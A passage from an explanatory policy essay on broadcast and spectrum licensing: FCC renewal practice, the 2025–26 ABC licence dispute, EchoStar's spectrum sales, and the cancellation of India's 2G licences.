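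The FCC then needed a way to favor existing license holders that a court would accept, and it found one in a dispute over WESH-TV in Daytona Beach, Florida, owned by Cowles Broadcasting. The challenger, Central Florida Enterprises, did better on some of the comparative criteria. Cowles had moved its main studio without permission, and related companies had been involved in mail fraud. The FCC renewed the license in 1976 by four votes to three. The appeals court reversed it in 1978, finding that the FCC had in effect presumed that Cowles should win. The FCC renewed the license again with a fuller explanation, and the court upheld the renewal in 1982.

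The resulting advantage is called a renewal expectancy. The better a station's past service, the more weight the FCC gave it against a challenger's strengths. The FCC offered three reasons:

- A challenger has only promises, while the station has a record.
- Owners who expect to keep a license will invest in the station.
- Replacing owners whenever a slightly better applicant appeared would disrupt the industry for little public benefit.

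The court accepted these reasons but said viewers might be baffled to learn that even the stations that rivals had singled out as weak never needed replacing.

Congress ended comparative challenges in 1996 by adding section 309(k) to the Communications Act, 27 years after Pastore proposed much the same rule. The FCC's *Defendants' Combined Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief in its dispute with ABC, quotes the test, which requires the FCC to renew a license if the station has served the public interest, the holder has committed no serious violations, and its other violations do not add up to a pattern of abuse. If a station fails the test, the FCC can impose conditions, grant a shorter term or, after a hearing, refuse renewal. It may not consider whether another applicant would serve the public better.

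The change also stopped an abuse in which some challengers applied for a channel mainly so that the station would pay them to withdraw. The FCC had restricted such payments in 1989.

### RKO General

RKO General, a General Tire subsidiary with 16 broadcast licenses, came closest to losing a whole group of stations. In 1965 Fidelity Television applied for RKO's channel in Los Angeles, and the case later spread to RKO's other stations. General Tire meanwhile disclosed illegal political contributions and improper payments abroad. In 1980 the FCC voted four to three to refuse renewal for RKO's television stations in Los Angeles, New York and Boston, which also put the other 13 licenses in doubt.

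The appeals court upheld only the Boston refusal, on the ground that RKO had not been candid with the FCC. In 1982 Congress passed a law guaranteeing renewal to a station that moved to a state with no commercial VHF station, and RKO kept its New York license by moving the station to New Jersey. In 1987 an administrative law judge found RKO unfit to hold any license. The FCC let RKO sell its remaining stations instead of taking away their licenses. Disney bought the Los Angeles station, and about a third of the price went to Fidelity for giving up its claim.

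RKO had one of the most serious records of misconduct in American broadcasting, but after more than two decades of litigation it had lost only one license outright. It also received less for some stations than an owner in good standing would have. A company that lied to its regulator could still reasonably expect to keep most of its property.

### Why enforcement was weak

A station accused of serving the public poorly could almost always point to some news, charity announcements or local programs. The FCC usually had no set minimum to compare them with, so it could rarely prove a breach. The three-hour guideline for children's television was an exception.

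The main penalty, loss of the license, was also too large for most offenses. Suppose a license is worth $200 million and a station saves $1 million by neglecting its duties. A $2 million fine would deter the station if it were certain to be imposed. A one-in-100 chance of losing the license has the same expected cost, but 99 violators would pay nothing while officials chose one to lose its license. Few officials want to impose such a loss on a station's employees and viewers, or defend it in court for ten years. In 1960, Congress let the FCC fine stations and grant short renewals, but the early fines could not exceed $10,000.

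Even when the FCC refused a renewal, it sometimes softened the consequences. In 1975 it refused to renew an Alabama state agency's eight educational television licenses because of racial discrimination. It then let the agency reapply, and the agency got the licenses back.

The FCC also depends on people with a stake in its decisions. The president appoints the commissioners, Congress controls their budget, and members of Congress need good relations with the stations that cover their campaigns. In December 2025, Brendan Carr, whom President Trump had made chairman that January, told a Senate committee that the FCC was not formally an independent agency.

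Finally, the FCC stopped collecting much of the evidence it would have needed to enforce stations' duties. In 1981 it replaced the long renewal application with a card with five questions. Stations still had to keep files for public inspection, and the FCC audited a small sample. At stations that weren't audited, someone in the audience had to notice a problem, gather proof and file a petition, and few people had the resources of the United Church of Christ to do this.

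This record also weakens Zlotlow's argument that the FCC can credibly threaten to revoke a license only if it gave the license away. Nearly all broadcast licenses were free for decades, yet the threat to revoke them was barely credible.

### The case for secure tenure

Supporters of easy renewal argue that owners will not spend money on a station they might soon lose. Suppose a new studio costs $6 million and will bring in $1 million a year for ten years, and the license comes up for renewal every three years. The owner's expected income from the studio depends on its chance of winning each renewal:

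| Chance at each renewal | Expected income | Does the owner build? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10.0 million | Yes |
| 90% | About $8.9 million | Yes |
| 50% | About $5.4 million | No |

The example leaves out interest. It also assumes that a losing owner cannot sell the studio to the winner, but it often could, which weakens the argument. The table shows that the owner will still invest if it faces a modest risk at each renewal. If renewal is certain, the license gives its holder no reason to spend money on local news instead of cheaper programs, so a regulator that wants investment in both studios and local news should make renewal likely but dependent on performance. The FCC described its renewal expectancy in these terms, though it almost never found a station's performance too poor.

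The free-speech argument is stronger. In September 1972 President Nixon told his aides that *The Washington Post*, then investigating the Watergate burglary, would have trouble renewing its television licenses. In early January 1973, groups that included several of Nixon's political allies applied for the channels of the *Post*'s two Florida stations. The *Post* kept both licenses, but it spent heavily on lawyers, and its share price fell by about half. No one has shown that Nixon organized the applications, but they were possible only because *Citizens* had kept renewals open to challengers, which reformers valued as a check on poor stations.

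Section 309(k) closed that route. It left officials with their own powers to investigate, to delay and to refuse renewal.

### ABC and the FCC, 2025–26

In March 2025 Carr told Disney, which owns ABC, that the FCC was investigating whether the company's diversity programs discriminated by race or sex. The FCC sent its first formal request for documents in June.

That September, the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel made remarks about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Two days after the broadcast, according to a complaint ABC later filed (ABC, 2026), Carr said companies could take action on Kimmel or there would be "additional work for the FCC ahead", which he called "the hard way". Nexstar, a station owner that needed FCC approval for a large merger, said it would stop carrying Kimmel's show, and ABC suspended the show the same day. Kimmel returned within a week.

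The FCC sent Disney a second document request in February 2026, and Disney answered on April 21. On April 27, Trump objected to another Kimmel joke and called for Kimmel to be fired. The next day, the FCC ordered all eight ABC-owned stations to apply for license renewal within 30 days. Their licenses were not due for renewal until 2028 at the earliest and 2031 at the latest, according to CBS News' *Disney and ABC sue FCC over early license renewals*. The FCC relied on a rule that lets it call for an early application when it considers one "essential to the proper conduct of a hearing or investigation". Except for an order to a smaller company, Bridge News, the day before, it had not used this power for more than fifty years.

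On May 28, the day the ABC stations filed, the FCC published its notice reminding broadcasters of their public-interest duties. Besides the trustee bargain, the notice covered rules against distorting news, broadcasting hoaxes and airing indecent material. In July Carr criticized ABC again for not airing a speech by Trump, according to comments the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press sent the FCC. By then a coalition of conservative groups had asked the agency to refuse renewal because of the network's alleged bias. The public sent more than 150,000 short comments, most of them supporting ABC, after the stations ran advertisements asking viewers to write.

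Disney, ABC and the stations sued on August 18, claiming that the FCC was retaliating against speech protected by the First Amendment. Judge Loren AliKhan of the federal district court in Washington heard arguments on October 6. On November 25 she issued a preliminary injunction that stops the early review while the case continues.

### The FCC's case and the court's answer

Carr defends the review as an ordinary use of powers that Congress gave the FCC. In a letter to Representative Yvette Clarke, Carr (2026) quoted the 1969 WLBT decision, which described broadcasters as "temporary permittees—fiduciaries—of a great public resource". Courts have held that intentional job discrimination can disqualify a license holder. Carr wrote that Disney's answers were "deficient, nonresponsive, and disingenuous", and that the FCC had reached no conclusion about the allegations.

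In court the FCC added that the discrimination inquiry began six months before Carr's remarks about Kimmel, so those remarks could not have caused it. The agency attributed the early review to Disney's April 21 answer. A renewal proceeding is public and can lead to a hearing with evidence, which would give officials more information than letters had. The stations could keep broadcasting during the proceeding and, if the FCC refused renewal, while they appealed. The FCC also argued that a company with $94 billion in annual revenue would not be easily frightened, and that only an appeals court could review its licensing decisions.

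To win a retaliation claim, a plaintiff must show that it engaged in protected speech, that officials did something serious enough to deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that they would not have done it without the retaliatory motive. AliKhan found that ABC was likely to succeed. According to Reason's *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses* (2026), she reasoned that losing the licenses would be an "existential" penalty, so early proceedings were enough to chill "a broadcaster of ordinary firmness". On motive, she wrote that Carr "has taken President Trump's rhetoric as his marching orders".

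Judge AliKhan acknowledged that the FCC may enforce the law as it sees fit, but said it may not use its powers to punish disfavored speech. She also rejected the FCC's argument that the suit should be dismissed because it belonged in an appeals court (Lindsay, 2026, *Judge Halts ABC Early License Renewal Order*).

The FCC's chronology is good evidence against any claim that Kimmel's jokes caused the original investigation. It explains less well why the FCC ordered early renewal 13 months into the inquiry and one day after Trump's complaint. The FCC did not send Disney its detailed list of deficiencies until May 15, more than two weeks after ordering early renewal. Disney's April answer could still explain the timing, and a preliminary ruling is not a final decision on the FCC's motive.

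Carr's letter also lists the FCC's penalties against other companies that failed to answer its inquiries properly, which range from about $20,000 to a proposed $300,000. Such amounts would mean little to Disney, which is a fair reason to want a stronger measure. But the FCC's next step was to question Disney's right to operate eight stations. A scale of larger fines would have given the agency an intermediate option.

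An FCC spokesperson called the decision wrong on the facts and the law. Carr says the agency will appeal, according to *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss* (Butts, 2026). The article mistakenly places AliKhan on the appeals court that would hear the case.

### Dormant powers and selective enforcement

Officials can leave a vague duty with a severe penalty unenforced for decades and still use it against a target they choose. They had rarely penalized a large broadcaster under the public-interest standard and had not used the early-renewal rule for half a century, but both remained in force. When officials used them against ABC, the lack of a recent pattern of similar cases made it hard to tell ordinary oversight from punishment.

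Carr denies singling anyone out. Besides Bridge News, the letter to Clarke cites an AM radio company that received a shortened renewal for repeatedly breaking record-keeping rules. It also accuses the previous, Democratic-led FCC of refusing, under political pressure, to renew hundreds of routine licenses. If true, this strengthens the case against giving any administration such broad discretion.

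How the FCC has handled complaints against the networks raises similar doubts. In January 2025 the outgoing Democratic chairwoman dismissed complaints about ABC, CBS and NBC stations, along with a challenge to Fox's Philadelphia license. Within a week Carr revived the first three but not the Fox challenge. Carr says the cases were treated consistently and notes that the Fox complaint concerned material on a separate cable channel. That difference is real, but a standard as broad as "the public interest" gives officials many such differences to choose from. The group behind the Fox challenge has asked the appeals court to make the full commission review the challenge, and in November 2026 the FCC opposed the request, according to Law360's *FCC Denies It's Foot-Dragging Review Of Philly TV License*.

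A license holder may also give in long before the regulator decides, as EchoStar did when the FCC questioned its use of mobile spectrum in 2025. The FCC's assurance that ABC could keep broadcasting during the review therefore addresses only part of the complaint. RKO kept operating most of its stations through two decades of proceedings. A news organization in that position would have had to consider how the regulator might react to every broadcast.

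Fixed review dates, measurable duties and penalties that rise in steps would reduce this danger, because officials would have to treat similar holders alike or explain why they had not. Courts can also help, but they usually act after the pressure has begun. *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that AliKhan refused ABC's request to bar the FCC from making informal threats, because ABC had not specified what future threats it feared. Kimmel's suspension in 2025 followed a remark in an interview, without any order from the FCC.

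## Resale, leasing and unused licenses

A license can also change hands between renewals if its holder sells it, which can correct a poor initial assignment. Suppose a lottery gives a license to a company that could earn $100 million from it, while a rival could earn $130 million. The two companies can agree on a price that benefits both if lawyers, delay and government approval cost $10 million, but not if they cost $40 million, in which case the less productive company keeps the license. Coase's case for auctions relied partly on this kind of trading.

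### Selling and leasing

Under section 310(d) of the Communications Act, a holder can sell its license only if the FCC finds that the transfer serves the public interest. The FCC may consider only the proposed buyer, not whether someone else would make better use of the license.

Leasing was harder until 2003. The FCC judged who controlled a license by a test called *Intermountain Microwave*, then 40 years old, according to RCR Wireless' *FCC issues final spectrum-leasing rules*. Control depended mainly on who ran the station from day to day. A company that leased idle frequencies and operated its own equipment on them seemed to have taken over the license, so the lease needed approval much as a sale did.

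The FCC (2003) replaced this test for leases. It now asks whether the holder keeps effective working control over the spectrum it leases out, and it recognizes two kinds of lease:

| | Spectrum manager lease | De facto transfer lease |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the leased spectrum | The license holder | The lessee |
| Who answers for compliance | The holder, which must supervise the lessee | Mainly the lessee |
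| FCC approval | Not needed, but the parties must notify the FCC | Needed, through a faster procedure |

The FCC also simplified approval for outright sales. The next year, the FCC (2004) cut delays further by allowing almost immediate approval of routine deals that raised no questions about competition or foreign ownership.

Supporters hoped that national carriers would lease unused frequencies to rural companies. Commissioner Michael Copps dissented because he thought the FCC was giving up a duty under section 310(d) and needed permission from Congress to do so, according to Urgent Communications' *FCC moves ahead with leasing plan*. A spectrum manager lease relies on the license holder to supervise a lessee that pays it rent, but the holder has good reason to be strict because it answers for the lessee's violations.

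### Large sales and holdouts

Companies have assembled whole networks by buying licenses from one another. Nextel spent the decade from 1987 buying most of the country's licenses for a dispatch radio service, which it turned into a cellular network. The FCC had issued these licenses site by site (Rosston and Skrzypacz, 2021, *Reclaiming Spectrum from Incumbents in Inefficiently Allocated Bands*). More recently, EchoStar agreed to sell licenses for $42.6 billion, more than the total bids in any FCC auction except AWS-3 and the C-band. Deals this large are poor evidence about small leases, which matter more to a rural carrier or a factory owner.

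Trading is hardest when a buyer needs licenses from many owners. Suppose a network would be worth $100 million but requires ten licenses, each worth $5 million to its present owner. At $8 million each, everyone would gain. But once the buyer has paid nine owners $72 million, the tenth can demand far more. The buyer could resell the nine licenses for about $45 million, so completing the network is worth an extra $55 million to it, and it might pay nearly that much for the last license. That would bring its spending to about $127 million for a network worth $100 million, and a buyer that foresees this may not buy any of the licenses.

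The companies that bought PCS licenses in the 1990s faced a mild version of this problem, because microwave links already occupied the band. The FCC gave the microwave users three years to negotiate their departure. They were entitled to their moving costs and could ask for more if they left early. Removing one link often helped several PCS companies, and each wanted another to pay, so the FCC set up a system to share the costs. Rosston and Skrzypacz say it worked well despite disputes over amounts and timing.

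The incentive auction gives better figures on what owners ask for when a buyer needs many of them at once:

| Spectrum the FCC tried to clear | What television stations demanded | What mobile companies offered |
|---|---|---|
| 126 MHz | $86.4 billion | $23.5 billion |
| 114 MHz | $54.5 billion | $21.5 billion |
| 108 MHz | $40.3 billion | $19.6 billion |
| 84 MHz | $10.1 billion | $19.6 billion |

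Raising the total from 84 to 108 megahertz would have cost about ten times as much per added megahertz as clearing the first 84. Holdouts may not explain all of that increase, since some stations may have valued broadcasting that highly. But the FCC's power to move stations limited what stations could demand. Of the 585 stations on the channels the FCC cleared, only 70 received more than their moving costs.

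Rosston and Skrzypacz conclude that thousands more negotiations would have been needed if mobile companies had bargained with stations privately. They had advised T-Mobile on the auction. Nobody has tried private bargaining on that scale, so there is no direct comparison.

### Idle licenses

Resale also lets a company profit from a license it never uses. Warehousing means holding a license without putting the spectrum to real use, either to sell it later or to keep it from competitors.

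A regulator cannot easily tell whether a company with an unused license is warehousing spectrum or waiting for a better time to build. A network might cost $1 billion today and $600 million in two years, once manufacturers make equipment for a new standard. A company waiting for the lower price leaves its spectrum idle now, as does one that plans to sell its license in two years. Equipment orders and tower leases are better evidence of a plan to build, but a speculator facing a deadline can arrange some of those too.

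Regulators have several tools against warehousing, each with a weakness:

| Tool | How it discourages warehousing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Build-out deadline | The holder must serve a set share of people or land by a certain date | The holder can build the minimum or ask for more time |
| Forfeiture | The holder loses a license it has not used | Lawsuits can keep the spectrum idle for years, and any existing customers lose service |
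| Annual fee | Holding idle spectrum costs money | The holder will pay if it expects the license to gain more in value, and companies still building must pay too |
| Use-or-share rule | Others may use the frequencies until the holder needs them | Few will invest heavily in equipment they may have to switch off |

### The attempt to build a fourth network

In July 2019, DISH accepted one of the most ambitious build-out deadlines as part of the deal that cleared the way for Sprint's merger with T-Mobile. It promised the FCC that its 5G network would be able to serve 70 percent of the population by June 2023, or it would pay a penalty of up to $2.2 billion. DISH also agreed to buy Sprint's prepaid business, which included Boost Mobile and had 9.3 million customers, for $1.4 billion, according to *Dish Details Deal to Become Fourth National Carrier* (Brome, 2019).

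DISH announced it had met the deadline, with more than 15,000 new cell sites (Brome 2023), and the FCC confirmed this in September 2023. But the network did not attract enough customers to replace those who left. At the end of 2025, EchoStar, DISH's parent, had about 7.5 million wireless subscribers.

EchoStar still had to extend service to more rural areas. In September 2024, FCC staff moved a June 2025 deadline for four groups of licenses to December 2026 and moved the final deadlines from December 2026 to June 2028, according to Fierce Network's *EchoStar*. In return, EchoStar agreed to cover 80 percent of the population, deploy 24,000 sites and build faster on hundreds of other licenses. VTel Wireless, a small Vermont carrier that had lost to DISH at auction, asked the FCC to reconsider the extension because the public had no chance to comment.

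SpaceX, which runs the Starlink satellite internet service, told the FCC that EchoStar was barely using its frequencies near 2 gigahertz and asked for access to them. EchoStar replied that SpaceX was trying to get the spectrum for free.

### Carr's letter and the sales

On May 9, 2025, Carr wrote to EchoStar's chairman, Charlie Ergen, that the FCC was opening an inquiry into whether EchoStar had met its deadlines, whether to withdraw the 2024 extension, and whether the company was adequately using its satellite frequencies. Carr complained that EchoStar had negotiated the extension "behind closed doors" with the previous administration.

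EchoStar said the inquiry left it unable to plan. It skipped interest payments of about $326 million on May 30 and $183 million on June 2. President Trump reportedly met Ergen and Carr in June and encouraged them to reach a deal.

In August EchoStar agreed to sell AT&T its licenses at 600 megahertz and 3.45 gigahertz for about $23 billion. On September 8 it announced that it would sell licenses near 2 gigahertz to SpaceX for about $17 billion, half in cash and half in stock, as Broadband Breakfast's *Carr Ends EchoStar Probes* (2025) reports. Carr ended the inquiry the same day. According to Fierce Network's *FCC ends investigation into EchoStar's 5G build, spectrum use*, he directed FCC staff to dismiss VTel's petition, confirm EchoStar's exclusive rights, and find that it had met its build-out duties under its current milestones. In November EchoStar and SpaceX added AWS-3 licenses held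 by Northstar and SNR, DISH's former bidding partners, to their deal, which brought the total for both sales to $42.6 billion.

FCC staff approved the sales on May 12, 2026. The FCC's *Applications of Spectrum Business Trust 2025-1, Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2026) waives the existing construction requirements for SpaceX and sets new ones, which the company can meet with satellites, towers or both. A trust will hold the licenses until SpaceX takes them over, probably around November 30, 2027.

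AT&T (2026) announced on July 28 that it had completed its purchase. The same month, a federal judge in Washington granted the Justice Department's request to release DISH from its commitment to build and run a national network, according to Law360's *Dish Freed From 5G Network Commitment*.

### The companies that built the network

DISH's wireless subsidiary and its affiliates had spent more than $13 billion on the network. Starting in September 2025, the subsidiary told thousands of suppliers that it no longer had to honor their contracts. It argued that the FCC had forced it to sell its spectrum and shut down the network, according to Fierce Network's *FCC gives conditional OK to EchoStar's spectrum sales to AT&T, SpaceX*. Capacity's *FCC approves $40bn EchoStar spectrum sale to AT&T and SpaceX* (2026) put the unpaid tower contracts at more than $9 billion.

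As a condition of the sales, the FCC made EchoStar put $2.4 billion into a fund for these suppliers. The subsidiary filed for bankruptcy on June 30, 2026, and its filings raised the possibility of using the fund toward an $8.8 billion debt to another EchoStar company. FCC staff ruled this out in *Applications of AT&T Mobility II LLC and EchoStar Corporation* (2026), because the fund was for companies that had built the network.

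Neenan (2026), in *Dish Reaches Settlements with Former Business Partners for $824 Million*, reports that by December 4 EchoStar's Dish subsidiary had settled 40 larger claims for about $804 million. The creditors had sought $2.74 billion, so they received about 29 cents on the dollar. The FCC had required EchoStar to build a network, but when the agency let it stop, EchoStar's suppliers bore much of the loss.

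### Idle spectrum or a forced sale

Carr presents the sales as a success for the secondary market. According to the FCC (2026), AT&T used temporary permission to switch on EchoStar's 3.45 gigahertz frequencies at 23,000 sites within weeks, which raised 5G download speeds by up to 80 percent. This is good evidence that the frequencies had been underused and that AT&T could use them quickly. But 80 percent is the best case, and the benefits of SpaceX's purchase remain a forecast until its new service operates.

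Critics say the FCC forced EchoStar to sell its spectrum. Ars Technica's *FCC angers small carriers by helping AT&T and Starlink buy EchoStar spectrum* (2026) makes this charge, and Carr's closing letter gives it some support. In it, Carr called for a finding that EchoStar had satisfied its build-out duties, but only after the company had agreed to sell. If EchoStar had satisfied those duties, the FCC had no reason to threaten its licenses over them. Carr's defenders can answer that the finding used the easier 2024 deadlines, which Carr had disputed, and that dropping the dispute got the spectrum into use sooner than a lawsuit would have. In June 2025, Blair Levin, an analyst at New Street Research, thought EchoStar had a good chance of winning in court but still expected a negotiated outcome because a long court fight would cost everyone too much.

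Lawrence Spiwak, who runs the Phoenix Center, a policy institute, criticized the inquiry before the sales. *The Curious Case of Brendan Carr Versus EchoStar* treats build-out duties as part of a contract. Companies account for these duties when they bid, so they will pay less if the FCC doesn't enforce them predictably. Spiwak faults Carr for offering no meaningful statistics to support the charge of warehousing. He also points out that FCC staff routinely make such decisions without a vote of the commissioners. Staff later approved EchoStar's $42.6 billion in sales the same way.

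Spiwak's contract argument also counts against the 2024 extension, which gave EchoStar easier terms than its rivals had expected when they bid against DISH. Spiwak warned that the inquiry could frighten lenders, making the deadlines harder to meet, and cited EchoStar's first missed interest payment. But EchoStar chose not to make that payment, so it is weak evidence that the company had run out of money.

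In a December 2025 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Greg Casar, both Democrats, warned that AT&T's purchase would end the chance of another major carrier emerging. They also asked for an impartial review of the sale to SpaceX because the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, had donated heavily to Trump's campaign and served in his administration. *Warren, Casar Warn DOJ, FCC of Potential Competition, Cost Issues* (2025), from Warren's office, summarizes the letter.

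Warren's office adds that consumers pay two to three times as much in markets with three networks as in markets with four. These markets probably differ in other ways, so the number of networks may explain only part of the gap. Boost had also been losing customers for years. It survives by using mainly AT&T's network, which makes it hard to undercut AT&T by much.

EchoStar gained on its licenses. DISH had bid about $13.5 billion at auction for the ones EchoStar sold to AT&T for $23 billion. But EchoStar lost much of what it had spent on its network, so the sale prices overstate its profit. Whether it profited from failing to meet its duties depends on whether the 2024 extension was justified. The FCC never decided that question because Carr had VTel's petition dismissed. Other license holders may still conclude that a company accused of warehousing can sell at a high price instead of losing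 its licenses.

### SpaceX's 800 megahertz purchase

In October 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy 14 MHz of nationwide spectrum in the 800 MHz band from Grain Management, an investment firm. *Earthquake in the Sky* (Hearn, 2026) cites a report that the price was about $8 billion in cash. SpaceX said the deal would help Starlink become a major American mobile carrier. Shares in AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon each fell about 6 percent in after-hours trading, which suggests that investors took the possible new competitor seriously. The purchase still needs FCC approval, according to Telecompaper's *SpaceX buys more mobile spectrum in 800MHz band*.

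Grain had bought the licenses from T-Mobile about two months earlier. DISH had planned to buy them for $3.6 billion under the 2019 agreement but never did. An owner that had paid that price in 2019 and left the spectrum idle would have gained about $600 million a year before interest, so only a very large annual fee would have made waiting unprofitable.

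## India's 2G licenses and their cancellation

In early 2008 India's Department of Telecommunications awarded 122 regional mobile licenses at a price set in 2001. Some of the winners soon brought in foreign investors at much higher valuations, and in 2012 the Supreme Court canceled all 122 licenses. The award let officials favor some companies and charge them too little. The cancellation wiped out investments, including some by companies that had taken no part in the award.

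### A fee carried over from 2001

In 2001 India chose a fourth mobile operator for each region by competitive bidding. The winning bids totaled Rs 1,658 crore for the whole country, or about $420 million at early 2008 exchange rates (a crore is ten million). In 2003 the cabinet approved a plan to charge a small fee for a license and a separate price for spectrum. India's government auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), found in its *Performance Audit Report on the Issue of Licences and Allocation of 2G* (2010) that the telecom department never carried out that part of the plan, and that new applicants kept paying the 2001 price for a license that included spectrum.

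India had fewer than 4 telephones per 100 people in 2001 and 18 by 2007. In August 2007 the regulator, TRAI, acknowledged that the old fee was no longer realistic. It still advised against auctioning second-generation (2G) spectrum, because newcomers would then pay far more than their established competitors. The telecommunications minister, A. Raja, made the same argument and added that more operators would bring lower prices. Fairness to newcomers is a reasonable aim, but a higher upfront fee would not necessarily have raised prices.

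### First come, first served

Under the department's rule, the date of an application decided its place in the queue. A successful applicant had 15 days to pay the fee and supply bank guarantees. The department changed this procedure in several steps, which CAG and the Supreme Court later reconstructed:

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| September 24, 2007 | The department announces that it will take no applications after October 1. It already has 167, and 408 more arrive in eight days. |
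| November 2, 2007 | Raja decides to consider only the 232 applications that arrived by September 25. Prime Minister Manmohan Singh suggests an auction and a higher fee, and Raja rejects the idea the same day. |
| January 7, 2008 | Raja gives priority to whoever meets the license conditions first. The department postpones a meeting at which the finance secretary could have objected. |
| January 10, 2008 | The department makes the changes public. At 2:45 p.m. it tells applicants to collect their offers at 3:30 p.m. |

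Sixteen companies collected 121 offers that afternoon. They met the conditions for 78 the same day and for the rest the next day. Thirteen applicants had bank drafts dated before the announcement, which the CAG took as evidence of a leak. The department replied that newspapers had already reported the September cut-off. Those reports could explain why applicants had their money ready, but not why officials replaced a 15-day period with a race lasting a few hours.

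The draft announcement kept the date of application as a tiebreaker for companies that complied on the same day, but Raja personally deleted that provision. Swan Telecom applied in March 2007 and received spectrum in Delhi in August 2008. Spice Communications, which had applied seven months before Swan, was still waiting in March 2010. The CAG also concluded that 85 of the 122 licenses went to ineligible companies.

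The low fee made a place near the front of the queue very valuable. If the department had charged what buyers were willing to pay, advance notice of the rule change would have been worth much less. If it had kept to the order of applications, the winners would still have received a windfall, but Raja would have had less influence over who they were.

### Four estimates of the lost revenue

The Norwegian operator Telenor soon paid Rs 6,120 crore for 67.25 percent of the new mobile business of Unitech, a property company. Etisalat of the United Arab Emirates paid Rs 3,217 crore for 44.73 percent of Swan. CAG used these deals for two of its four estimates of what the government had lost.

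The other two came from an offer by S Tel, one of the 2007 applicants, and from India's 2010 auction of 3G spectrum. S Tel had offered the government Rs 13,752 crore over ten years for a national license, which CAG valued at Rs 8,825 crore in 2008 money. All amounts in the table are in Rs crore:

| Benchmark | Price of a national license | Loss on the 122 licenses | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
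| Sale of Swan shares | 7,758 | 33,230 | 57,666 |
| S Tel's offer | 8,825 | 38,950 | 67,364 |
| Sale of Unitech shares | 9,100 | 40,442 | 69,626 |
| 3G auction | 16,750 | 102,498 | 176,645 |

The Unitech estimate works as follows:

- If 67.25 percent of the company was worth Rs 6,120 crore, all of it was worth about Rs 9,100 crore (6,120 ÷ 0.6725).
- The 122 regional licenses had brought in Rs 9,014 crore, as much as 5.44 national licenses at the old fee of Rs 1,658 crore.
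- At Rs 9,100 crore each, 5.44 national licenses would have brought in about Rs 49,456 crore.
- Subtracting the Rs 9,014 crore that the government did collect leaves a loss of Rs 40,442 crore.

The CAG then added Rs 15,132 crore for 35 approvals that let companies use a second mobile technology, and Rs 14,052 crore for extra spectrum given to established operators. More than 40 percent of the total therefore comes from these two items, not from the 122 licenses.

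This method has a serious weakness, because CAG itself describes Telenor's payment as new capital for the business. If all of it went into the company, the Rs 9,100 crore valuation includes Rs 6,120 crore of Telenor's cash. Without that cash, the business was worth about Rs 2,980 crore, and the same calculation gives a loss of about Rs 7,200 crore on the 122 licenses. Unitech also said it had put six months of work and Rs 2,100 crore into the company. Even so, Rs 2,980 crore is 80 percent more than the license had cost a few months earlier.

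The 3G auction explains most of the range. CAG justified the comparison by citing TRAI's view that 2G networks had improved enough to compare with 3G. The department objected, and Knowledge at Wharton's *India's Telecom Scam* adds that the 3G bidders had clearly overpaid. The government also sold three or four 3G licenses in each region, whereas the 2008 award averaged more than five. Auctioning that many licenses would probably have lowered the price of each.

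S Tel's offer is better evidence because an applicant made it in writing before the award. But the offer came with conditions the department considered unacceptable, and S Tel withdrew it in 2010.

The CAG called all its figures "presumptive" and acknowledged that the size of the loss was debatable. Firstpost's *It wasn't about Rs 1.76 lakh cr* notes that the auditor never chose the highest figure as its final opinion. That figure, Rs 1.76 lakh crore (about $32 billion at 2012 exchange rates), still dominated the public debate. Kapil Sibal, who succeeded Raja as minister, said there had been "no loss", according to The Hindu. S Tel's willingness to pay several times the fee makes that hard to believe.

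### The Supreme Court's judgment and its later opinion

Campaigners and the politician Subramanian Swamy asked the Supreme Court to cancel the licenses, which it did on February 2, 2012. The Court declined to consider the CAG's findings because parliamentary committees were still examining them. Its judgment relied on the department's own records and did not depend on any of the disputed estimates.

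Justice Singhvi (2012), in *Union Of India & Ors vs Centre For*, wrote that a first-come, first-served rule has a "fundamental flaw" because anyone with access to officials can learn early that the government is about to give something away and apply first. The judgment found that Raja wanted to favor some companies and had stage-managed the events of January 10. It held that the state must use a well-publicized auction when it transfers scarce natural resources.

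The Court set the cancellation to take effect after four months and later extended the deadline. It ordered the government to auction the spectrum and seven companies to pay costs. The three that had sold large stakes to investors paid Rs 5 crore each, a tiny fraction of the money involved. One operator argued that it had already invested Rs 6,000 crore. Singhvi recorded this but did not weigh the losses of investors or customers against the reasons for canceling. The Court did not cancel older licenses, including those sold at the same 2001 fee, because their holders were not parties to the case.

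The government asked the Supreme Court of India to review its February judgment, then withdrew the request in May 2012. The president had meanwhile asked the Court whether the duty to hold auctions covered every natural resource. In September a larger panel of judges advised that it did not, though they read the February judgment as requiring auctions for spectrum. They reasoned that the constitution requires the government to distribute resources for the common good, and that raising the most revenue is not always the best way to do so. A government might, for example, offer resources cheaply to attract an industry. Courts would still strike down an arbitrary or unfair choice.

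### The November 2012 re-auction

The government hoped to raise Rs 40,000 crore from spectrum that year. Business Standard's *2G spectrum auction flops; gets a meagre Rs 9,407 cr* reports that the re-auction ended after two days with bids of Rs 9,407.64 crore (about $1.7 billion), while the 3G auction had run for 35 days and raised Rs 67,719 crore. Nobody bid in Delhi, Mumbai, Karnataka or Rajasthan. The government sold only 42.4 percent of the main band on offer, according to Fierce Network's *Telenor regains India license*.

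Sibal treated the 2012 auction's poor result as proof that the CAG was wrong. NDTV's *2G spectrum auction flops; less than Rs. 10K crore bids received* quotes his calculation that the sale would have raised Rs 100,000 crore at the 3G price. The comparison is evidence against the highest estimate, but the auction cannot show what spectrum would have sold for in 2008, before years of price wars and the mass cancellation of licenses.

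The reserve price also discouraged bidders. TRAI had based its recommendation of Rs 18,000 crore for five megahertz nationwide on the 3G auction, and the cabinet reduced it only to Rs 14,000 crore. Knowledge at Wharton explains that a much lower reserve would have exposed ministers to new accusations of selling too cheaply. According to Vantage Asia's *2G spectrum auctions*, operators also complained that the department was creating an artificial scarcity by withholding some of the canceled spectrum. But more than half of the main band went unsold, so the price was probably the larger obstacle.

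The national average reserve price was about seven times the 2008 fee per megahertz, and companies still bought spectrum in 18 of the 22 regions. This suggests the old fee was too low in most of the country, even if CAG's highest figure was far too high. After further cuts in the reserve price, an auction in February 2014 raised about Rs 61,000 crore, though part of that was for a more valuable band.

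### Losses after the cancellation

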